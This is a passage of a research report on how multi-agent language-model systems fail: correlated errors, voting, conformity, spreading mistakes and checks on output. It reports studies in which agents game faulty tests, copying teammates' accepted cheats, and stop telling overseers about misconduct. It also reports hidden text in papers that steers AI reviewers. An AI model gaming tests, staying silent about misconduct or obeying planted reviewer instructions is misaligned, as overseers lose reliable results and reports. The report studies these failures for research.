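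|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 to 2 | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 6 to 1 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 7 to 0 | 99.7% | 72% |

If seven models either all share a single random draw or all vote separately, a 6-to-1 vote is much better evidence that the majority answer is right than a unanimous vote, because one dissenter proves that the models voted separately. Real models share some influences rather than all or none, so in practice a dissenter is weaker evidence that the others voted separately.

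### Models that make the same mistakes

Companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so a misconception that is common online can end up in all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance if a question had three equally tempting wrong options. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so models may be becoming less independent as they improve.

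*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found even more overlap. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%, so a user who polled all 15 would have paid for 14 extra models and got less accurate answers overall. Shared errors are one possible reason, but a vote that counts weak and strong models equally can be less accurate than the strongest model even if their errors are independent.

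Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, analyze two models that separately judge whether a claim is true. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model wrongly accepts, and $\rho$ the correlation between these mistakes. The probability that both accept a false claim is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. Both would accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, but about 2.5%, five times as many, if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. In tests of 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

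For larger panels, statisticians often convert $n$ votes with equal pairwise correlation $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent votes, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. The seven voters who share half their draws have a correlation of 0.5, so they are equivalent to 1.75 independent votes. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine of the most capable models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. By this formula, their average correlation would be about 0.44.

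Asking models about opposite statements can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. If both also accept the true statement in six of those ten, the check reveals six shared errors. In the other four, at least one model accepts only the false statement, so it doesn't contradict itself and the check can't prove that both models are wrong. The method therefore gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, and that minimum is close to zero for models that rarely contradict themselves.

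Models might also fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose seven models each have a 95% chance of being right on half the questions and a 45% chance on the rest, and their errors on any given question are independent. Each model is right 70% of the time overall. The majority is almost always right on the easy questions but only 39% of the time on the hard ones, or 69.6% overall, so voting does no better than a single model. A unanimous answer would still be right about 98% of the time, because unanimity usually means that the question was easy.

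*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper, reports that question difficulty explains most joint failures. Across 27,842 questions, a measure of agreement between models fell from 0.498 to a residual correlation of about zero once the analysis accounted for difficulty. The result is a useful reason not to treat every shared error as a sign of shared training. But this kind of analysis estimates difficulty from how often the models fail. If all the models had learned the same falsehood, a question about it would look difficult, so adjusting for difficulty can remove some of the shared errors the analysis is meant to detect.

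### Agreement that comes from discussion

Models that start with different answers can also influence one another through their messages. Suppose the seven independent voters split 4 to 3, and the three in the minority then adopt the majority's answer. A reader who sees only the final 7 to 0 vote might think the answer is 99.7% likely to be right, when the original votes support only 70%.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the answer changes caused by other agents from those a model makes when it reconsiders alone. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on 1,040. In separate tests on those 1,040 questions, the copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they saw the others' answers, and 51% when they also saw the others' reasoning. Without the test in which each copy reconsidered alone,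 an experimenter might have attributed all the changes to the other agents.

Hao and colleagues call it strict conformity when an agent keeps its answer when reconsidering alone but switches to a peer's answer after seeing its peers' answers without their reasoning. This happened in 960 of the 3,277 cases in which the agent had kept its answer when reconsidering alone. In the first version of their paper, from June 2026, they reported that 57 to 77% of such changes, depending on the model, turned right answers into wrong ones. Arslan (2026) repeats this range in *Audit Without Verification*. The October version of Hao and colleagues' paper gives a different account of the main experiment.

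| Change through strict conformity | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 295 | 31% |
| Wrong to right | 349 | 36% |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 316 | 33% |

The first version reported 63.6% for this experiment, which is exactly the combined share of the 295 and the 316, so it evidently counted switches between two wrong answers as switches from right to wrong. The October version finds that helpful changes were at least as common as harmful ones for every combination of model and benchmark, though the estimates outside the main experiment are uncertain.

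Conformity was therefore less harmful than the first version suggested, but it hardly favored right answers over wrong ones. Among agents that had kept their answers when alone, 20% of those with a right answer gave it up for a peer's wrong one, and 19% of those with a wrong answer adopted a right one. About half of the agents with wrong answers had no peer with the right answer, so they couldn't have copied it.

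Discussion can also lead more agents to support an answer without making the majority right more often. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone and to 45.9% when they read one another's reasoning. But the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right about 77.4% of the time in both cases, and reading the reasoning took 57% more tokens.

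A plausible argument can make models more likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer. In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues showed models one peer's wrong answer to questions chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it was shown alone and 87% of the time when it came with a specific but false argument. The argument raised adoption from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. These rates are probably much higher than in an ordinary debate, but the argument increased adoption in all three models. Agents can also learn to cheat from one another.

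Many debate systems stop as soon as the agents agree, which *From Debate to Decision* (2026) found to be risky. Of 1,963 cases in which the agents initially disagreed, 469 (24%) ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer by the third round. On engineering questions, stopping at consensus gave the right answer only 82.6% of the time, and nothing about the agreement itself showed which answers were wrong.

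### The Binghamton protocol

Ahmed Abdeen Hamed and Luis Rocha of Binghamton University combined voting with a reference source to stop chatbots from inventing medical terms. They gave seven open-source models the same symptoms in everyday language, according to the university's *AI without hallucinations* (2026). Each model had to consult an authoritative database of medical terminology and return a term with its official identification number. The answers then went to a vote. Over 10,000 experiments, at least four models supported 76.85% of the answers, and two or three supported the rest. The university reports no unmatched terms and no hallucinations.

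Checking the database could have produced most of that result without a vote. If a model returns a term with an invented number, a program can look up the number and reject it, whether the system has one model or seven. Voting would also remove many invented numbers, since two models are unlikely to make up the same one, but the lookup is simpler and more certain.

Neither looking up a medical term's code nor counting the models' votes proves that the term fits the patient. If someone describes a burning feeling in the chest after meals and a model returns the correct code for a heart condition, the model may still have misinterpreted the symptom. *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, which tested ChatGPT's biomedical claims, dealt with a similar problem by checking terms against medical vocabularies and the links between them against published abstracts.

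Voting might help a system choose between real terms, which would be its most useful contribution. Binghamton University doesn't report how often the chosen terms were correct, or how one model with the database compares with seven. The 10,000 experiments therefore can't show how much of the protocol's reliability comes from voting. A direct test would give the same symptoms to one model and to seven, each with and without the database, and have doctors judge the terms without knowing which system produced them.

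Hamed suggests drawing seven models at random from a hundred and repeating the experiment many times to increase confidence in the vote. Repetition would give a more precise estimate of what such models usually answer, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most of them share or one that comes from the database they all consult.

### Nine adjudicators and a rejected paper

Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) reports that nine AI adjudicators who had read reviews by other AI models unanimously recommended accepting a research paper that a conference had rejected. When they read the original human reviews instead, most recommended rejection.

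In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. They used up to eight reviewers from different model families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The study followed the stages of real peer review: separate reviews, the authors' rebuttal, discussion among the reviewers, and a decision by an area chair, who weighs the reviews. At each stage, the researchers compared the models' judgments with the recorded human judgments.

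Each model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, but the eight models together were only as good at scoring papers as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Their combined reviews missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

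In a separate experiment, all nine adjudicators disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they had AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they had human reviews. Even if nine independent adjudicators had each disagreed with the conference half the time, all nine would have done so on only 0.2% of submissions ($0.5^9$). The actual adjudicators read the same reviews, so a weakness that the reviews left out was hard for any of them to notice.

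The difference between 11.2% and 5.8% doesn't prove that the AI reviews led to worse decisions. The conference had based its decisions on the human reviews, so adjudicators who read those reviews could more easily predict the outcome. Conferences also reject good papers, so the nine may sometimes have been right. The main measure of missed weaknesses also doesn't count real problems that only the models found. The experiment is evidence that a unanimous verdict can depend on what the panel reads, but it is weaker evidence of how often the panel is wrong.

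*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites another disappointing result for panels, from an evaluation of a system that supports decisions about children's medical care. Panels of different models acting as judges agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians.

### What makes agreement more informative

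The easiest improvement is to have each model answer before it sees any other model's answer. The software can then report the first vote along with the final one, so a user can tell whether a 7 to 0 vote was unanimous from the start or began as 4 to 3 and changed during discussion. This prevents the effects of persuasion from being counted as extra evidence, though it doesn't remove errors from shared training. Telling agents to be more independent during the discussion is less promising. When Hao and colleagues gave this instruction to the agents most likely to copy a peer, it reduced both helpful and harmful copying and produced no detectable gain in accuracy.

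Agreement is also a better sign that an answer is right if the models work from different evidence. Two doctors who each examine a patient can catch more than two who read the same note. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) gave eight AI systems damaged records to repair. All eight failed together on 6.98% of the records when they received the same damaged version, compared with 4.59% when each received its own version. The average failure rate hardly changed, from 59.2% to 59.9%. The result did not meet the study's own criteria for confirming the effect, and in Zinner's earlier work, varying the route to the evidence helped less than replacing a model did. The idea is sensible, but it still has little experimental support. Each model also needs enough evidence to answer alone, or the network will have to combine clues scattered among the models.

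In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, using models from different families did little to prevent shared errors. The tests used simple classifiers that read whether a model internally treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Their formula shows why accuracy can matter more. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, so that the correlation drops to 0.26, cuts this to 8.2%. Replacing it with a model that accepts only 10% of false claims cuts it to 6.3%, even if the correlation stays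 at 0.36. Wei, Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies on their panels, including more diverse models and prompts that discouraged conformity. None restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores.

A network should also pass dissenting answers on to the user. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, far more often than the majority vote was. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. A lone dissenting answer is therefore a reason to check again, but it doesn't establish the right answer. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) tried passing on disagreement in the review of one conference submission. AI supervisors flagged human ratings that seemed stronger than the written critiques supported, and the area chair received the conflicting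 signals without automatic averaging. The chair rejected the paper, as the conference had, and reported no clear change in workload, though one case can show only that the procedure is workable.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses disagreement among three judges, from different model families, to choose which cases to examine further. The judges decide whether a review has found an error that the researchers planted in a paper, working from the review and a description of the error. If they split ambiguously or have low confidence, one of them reads the full paper and decides. Only 7.4% of the decisions remained low-confidence after this step. Reading the paper adds evidence that the panel didn't have, but the system skips this step when all three judges are confidently wrong.

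## How do errors and bad habits spread between models?

The members of a panel can all be wrong because they learned the same mistake or because one persuaded the others. When agents divide up a task, a mistake can also spread because later agents build on earlier work. The amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 that Kim and colleagues reported only estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, so they don't explain how mistakes spread. To find out, researchers read the traces of failed runs, or plant a mistake in a network and record what the other agents do with it.

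### What goes wrong in failed runs

Much of this work uses MAST, a taxonomy that Mert Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2025. Annotators read about 150 traces and described what had gone wrong without a fixed list of categories, then grouped their descriptions into 14 failure modes. To test the definitions, they labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording. Their agreement, corrected for chance, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Annotators who hadn't helped refine the definitions would probably agree less. A language model then applied the categories to more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks for building networks.

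| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task (11.8%), disobeying a role (1.5%), repeating a step (15.7%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation (2.2%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), drifting off the task (7.4%), withholding information (0.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), acting against one's stated reasoning (13.2%) |
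| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early (6.2%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), incorrect verification (9.1%) |

A hypothetical travel-booking network can illustrate one failure mode from each group. The user wants a hotel in Portland, Oregon, for at most $200 a night. The booking agent proposes a room at $240, and the orchestrator disobeys the task by approving it because the price is close to the budget. The booking agent then reads on the hotel's website that guests must log in with a phone number, but it withholds this from the orchestrator and reports only that the login failed, so the orchestrator sends the same email address again. Once the booking goes through, a checker verifies it incorrectly, confirming the name and dates and approving it although the hotel is in Portland, Maine.

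A single agent could also overspend or approve the wrong city, so finding these failures in a network doesn't show that the network caused them. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, applied MAST to single agents that diagnose failures in computer systems. They present the shares in the table as their own results, but the numbers match those of Cemri and colleagues and include a share for ignoring another agent's input, which can't happen when there is only one agent.

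Their comparison of failed and successful runs is more informative. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. If half of all runs fail, a run with incorrect verification has an 83% chance of having failed with Gemini ($0.66/(0.66+0.14)$) but only a 65% chance with GPT-OSS-120B. Repeating a step was a much weaker sign of failure, because it was common in both failed and successful runs.

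Part of the link between incorrect verification and failure holds by definition. If an agent checks a wrong answer and submits it anyway, the check was incorrect. Even with a better check, the agent would still have had to find the right answer, so the 66% doesn't mean that better checking would have fixed two thirds of the failed runs.

MAST's categories also don't fit every failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied MAST to three failed forecasts. In one, criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. In another, later agents gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had substance. These two failures fit MAST's second and third groups. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint between their forecasts, which didn't match any single mode.

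### How a wrong claim survives discussion

Tracking how a mistake spreads through a network requires a definition of when an agent has adopted it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines adoption as committing to a false claim or using it as a premise, so an agent that repeats the claim only to dispute it hasn't adopted it. The network reaches false consensus if the claim's coverage, which in the simplest version is the share of agents that have adopted it, stays above a threshold for several rounds. With a threshold of 60%, a network of five agents would reach false consensus if four of them adopted the claim and held to it for that long.

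A claim can also change as it passes from one agent to the next. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) breaks each agent's output into single claims and tracks whether the next agent preserves, softens, corrects or amplifies them. For example, "sales may have fallen" could become "sales fell" in one agent's summary and "sales fell because of the price rise" in the next. Someone who read only the last summary couldn't tell that the original claim was uncertain.

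The largest study of how errors survive debate is *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026). Pitre, Hou and colleagues ran open-weight models on 7,300 tasks, including medical questions, finance, ethics and coding, and collected the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. Language models sorted the errors into six broad categories and 24 narrower ones. As a check, people described what had gone wrong in 200 of the debates before seeing the categories, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of the narrower categories.

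The researchers also recorded how often the agents' first majority survived in six of the datasets.

| First majority | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (39% of debates) | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| Wrong (61% of debates) | 20.7% | 40.6% |

When the first majority was wrong, it stayed wrong after discussion about two thirds of the time. When some agents in the minority began with the right answer, the group adopted it in only about 30% of cases. Pitre and colleagues emphasize these failures, but the same table shows that discussion raised the share of right answers from 39% to 56%. Part of that improvement may come from agents that began by answering "unknown". Results varied by subject, and on ethics questions discussion turned a right majority wrong nearly four times as often as it turned a wrong one right.

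Reasoning errors appeared in about 35% of both failed and successful debates. Persistent wrong framing, meaning that the agents kept misunderstanding the question in the same way, appeared in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Premature consensus appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. The annotating model wasn't told which debates had succeeded, but its input showed whether the agents had corrected a mistake. A debate that ends with its mistake uncorrected is likely to fail, so these differences, like those for incorrect verification, partly follow from how the categories are defined.

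On two sets of questions that required linking several facts, letting agents search for evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven on the same questions did not significantly reduce failures. Larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but suppressed correct minority answers more often. An agent that can search can check a disputed fact instead of deferring to the majority.

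Early mistakes can also persist without any discussion between models. Jha and colleagues changed the order in which a single agent examined evidence, so that it followed the path from the symptoms to the cause. With no new information, the share of cases the agent diagnosed correctly in most of its runs rose by between 14% and 70%, depending on the model. A network that passes a faulty early conclusion down a chain may therefore be reproducing a weakness its models already have.

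### Seventeen experiments on cheating

Agents can also pick up forbidden ways of working from one another, such as reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The reported total of 20,111 agents includes some agents once for each round they took part in, so the number of separate agents is closer to 12,000. About 80% of the 20,111 ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

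Each agent received a programming problem with visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions prohibited code written to satisfy particular test inputs and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty. A cheating agent usually wrote code that returned the expected wrong answer.

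In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. A program marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Because one test was faulty, the program marked successful cheats "accepted" and correct solutions "rejected".

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, so they couldn't have copied the cheating from teammates. Vaid traced it to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When agents in teams saw an empty record but not the sentence, only 4 of 68 did.

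Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. This comparison appears to come from the live teams, where teammates determined what was in the record. If some problems are easier to cheat on than others, agents working on those problems will both see more cheats and cheat more, even if they never copy one another. The gap may therefore overstate the effect of seeing a cheat.

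Other experiments avoid this difficulty by planting the record. Vaid put a real cheater's code in the record and changed one feature at a time. Each condition used the same model and problems, and the agents couldn't choose what they saw, so a consistent difference between conditions must come from the feature that changed. One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
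|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate by 52 percentage points, a very large effect but well short of the 90-point gap in the live teams. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

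### Permission or a working example

When an agent sees that a teammate's cheat was accepted, it learns how to pass the test and has reason to think that cheating is allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the code the same and changed its label. When the record also stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%.

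In another experiment, a model reviewed the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record as working examples for later agents, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34%) cheated. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would prevent this.

Some agents may also have taken the accepted code as evidence that the test was right. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, cheating fell from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1 but only from 95% to 81% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that trusted the faulty test made a different kind of mistake from those that gamed it knowing it was wrong, but both broke the rule against writing code for particular test inputs.

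The habit carried over to new problems only while the agent kept its history. In one continuous conversation, 70% of agents who had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore prevent some bad habits from carrying over, but it also loses useful context.

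### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first of two programming problems, cheating rose from 11% in the round after the first planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

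The difference between 44% and 2% measures the effect of a neighbor less cleanly than the planted records do, because apart from the planted agents, nobody assigned the neighbors to cheat. Seeing others fail also increased cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none of the agents with an empty record did.

On the second problem, no agent cheated except the planted cheater in each network. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks therefore comes from a single programming problem, and one persistent cheater isn't always enough to make it spread. The numbers of agents imply that eight networks worked on the first problem and four on the second.

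### Why other experiments found smaller effects

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) added a scripted fourth teammate to 420 teams of three agents. They used seven models and coding tasks with a similar faulty test. Each team was randomly assigned a teammate that said it had cheated and that everyone did, one that said it had reported the problem honestly, or one that stayed silent. The cheating rate was 66.2% with the cheating teammate, 62.9% with the silent one and 55.7% with the honest one. Compared with silence, the cheating message added about 14 cheaters among the 420 agents in each condition, and the honest message prevented about 30.

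The cheating teammate had a much smaller effect than in Vaid's experiments, probably because the designs differed. All the agents were told that they had already failed three times and that the task would be accepted when every test passed, so most cheated even when the teammate was silent. Some models almost always or almost never cheated, which left little room for a message to change their behavior. The teammate also posted only one line of text, and every agent had a different task, so no agent received code to copy. Vaid's larger effects may depend on a working example or an official label.

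Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, examined when cheating persists. They used training to produce agents that cheated, then gave the agents' code to other models as examples. The definitions in their analysis lead to a simple approximation. Let $x$ be the share of cheats among the solutions that pass the tests, and suppose each new agent sees $k$ of these solutions. Let $\theta$ be the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat, and $u$ the chance that it solves the task honestly after seeing none. While $x$ is small, an agent has about a $kx$ chance of seeing a cheat. A share $kx\theta$ of attempts will then be new cheats and about $u$ will be genuine solutions, so the next share of cheats is roughly

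$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\theta}{u}\,x.$$

Cheating grows if $k\theta$, the number of examples times the chance of copying, is greater than $u$, the share of tasks that agents can solve honestly. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the share of cheats falls by more than a third at each step if $u$ is 80%, but rises by two thirds if $u$ is 30%. The experiments fit this pattern. On the full set of tasks, genuine solutions usually diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it sometimes increased.

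The ranking of models also differed from Vaid's. Claude Opus 4.7 adopted one kind of cheat in up to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. The outcome can change with the model's version and the kind of cheat, so buyers can't infer from Vaid's results that one company's models are generally immune. A low rate can also mean that a model failed to understand or reproduce the cheat.

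### When a network corrects itself

Honest agents reduced cheating in several of these experiments, but the effect depended heavily on when and where they spoke. Vaid had an honest agent post a warning in the team chat, naming the faulty test and the rule. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed a cheat without a label, compared with 82% if the record labelled the cheat as accepted. In another experiment, one unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. An honest agent's note in the record had almost no effect, perhaps because agents paid more attention to the chat.

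According to Vaid, some agents in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri et al., 2026) reported a cheat to the rest of the group but didn't have the tools to stop it from spreading. Vaid suggests that warnings fail once the system has accepted the cheat. A simpler explanation is that an agent that can't remove a submission can't do much about it, however early it warns the others. An experiment could test this by letting some agents withdraw an accepted solution and others only report it.

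Agents that refuse to take part in misconduct may still fail to report it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained agents with rewards for the group's results. In one scenario, at least 99% of the engineer agents refused to sign a falsified safety report at every stage of training, but the share that also told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40% before returning to 68%. In another test, the share of runs in which an agent alerted the evaluations team fell from 77% to zero and did not recover. The agents usually still considered raising the alarm in their reasoning. A developer who tested only for refusals would have missed the decline in reporting.

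Showing every agent what happened to a cheater can also do harm. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) found that disclosing all monitoring actions, including punishments, made corruption worse in groups that an adversary was attacking. The agents could see other agents' misconduct and the cases that oversight had failed to stop. The experiment didn't separate these influences, so a network might still benefit from publishing some decisions while keeping details of the misconduct private.

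### How closely the experiments resemble real work

The shared record in Vaid's experiments resembles a code repository with automatic tests, where the tests can be wrong and agents often read earlier agents' code. But repositories don't usually have a faulty test for every task, and rejected code often stays out of the main version. So the finding that agents copy rejected cheats is most relevant to systems that keep failed attempts in shared memory.

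Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they say more about how cheating spreads than about how often it begins. Still, a low rate among single agents can matter in a large team. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.93^{16} = 0.69.$$

The other experiments also simplify real work. The debates that Pitre and colleagues studied used open-weight models that exchanged answers over a few rounds, rather than agents that share files for weeks. Hu and colleagues deliberately trained their original models to cheat. In ordinary software projects, agents can ask a person about a suspicious test, and people may notice a cheat after a customer complains. But longer projects give a bad habit more time to spread before anyone notices. None of these experiments measured how often bad habits spread in deployed systems.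 A company could begin to estimate this by running hidden tests on accepted code from the beginning and end of a project and comparing the failure rates.

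## Which checks on a network's output can be relied on?

A company that runs hidden tests on its agents' code doesn't have to trust any model's opinion of that code. But writing tests takes effort, and asking another model to read the work takes almost none. The largest comparison of these two approaches comes from *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a paper server and a chat workspace.

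*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes laboratories where AI agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. Human staff chose the topics and supplied hardware and money, but the rules didn't allow them to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or examined language models small enough for other agents to rerun the code. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from.

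### From a number to the code behind it

The ledger makes it easy to check reported numbers. If a paper reports an accuracy of 92%, another agent can recalculate it from the output file. Agents did this for a selection of headline findings and reproduced every claim they tested. Invented or miscopied numbers, a common worry with language models, therefore seem to have been rare in those findings.

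However, the number in a file can be misleading if the code that produced it was faulty. When the referees at the agents' journal ran out of computing credit, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three waiting submissions instead, and within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each. One program that was meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Another study's prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Recalculating that study's accuracy from the saved results would probably have reproduced the inflated figure, because the replacements would already have been in the file.

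The editor warned the other agents. Less than two minutes later, one of them checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

### What the referees could tell from the text

The journal's usual referees were models that read only the text of a paper. In one test, they received 16 drafts with a known flaw and 16 corrected versions. They caught the flaw in 11 of the broken drafts, which sounds fairly good, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions. If half of all drafts are broken, an objection from these referees raises the probability that a draft is broken from 50% to only

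$$\frac{11/16}{11/16 + 10/16} = 0.52.$$

The corrected versions disclosed the limitation that the broken drafts had hidden. Some of the ten objections may still have been fair, since a disclosed limitation can be a good reason to criticize a paper. But an editor would have learned almost nothing about which papers misled their readers. The agent editor concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

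A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data.

| Type of criticism | Tested | Overturned the paper's headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The referees were useful for deciding what to test. About half of the scripts based on major criticisms overturned a headline, compared with a fifth of those based on minor ones, so an editor with little time should start with the major criticisms. But nobody could tell which major criticisms were decisive until the scripts ran. The table shows shares of criticisms, and one paper can attract several, so the first row doesn't mean that half the papers were wrong.

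Scripts can also be wrong. A referee might object that a method works only on easy questions, and the script might define "easy" in a way the referee didn't intend. Before withdrawing a paper, someone should read the script as well as its result.

The study gives other reasons to distrust judges that only read. All 21 text-only judge configurations that the researchers tried failed a simple check of whether they could tell a paper from a version with its words scrambled, which should be easy for a judge that follows the argument. Many agents shared model families and blind spots, so adding referees would not necessarily have helped. Authors can also manipulate a judge that reads whatever they submit. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, reports that figures in published papers were found to contain hidden text instructing AI reviewers to assess the papers favorably.

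### Correct numbers and wrong conclusions

Running the code didn't solve the agents' most common problem, which was misunderstanding what their results meant. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated it as proof that there was no effect. A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the experiment was too small.

Suppose a new training method really raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 70%, and a researcher tests each version on 50 questions. The standard error of the difference is

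$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 9.5 percentage points. Even if the researcher measures the improvement exactly right, at 10 points, the 95% interval runs from about -9 to +29 points and includes zero. An experiment of this size would miss the effect about four times in five. An abstract that concluded "the method has no effect" would be wrong, although every number in the paper was correct and anyone could reproduce it.

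A program can help catch this mistake by printing the interval next to the claim, but someone still has to decide, preferably before the experiment, how large an effect would have to be to matter. If only an improvement of 5 points or more matters, an interval from -2 to +2 supports the conclusion that the method isn't useful, while an interval from -9 to +29 is too wide to show whether it is.

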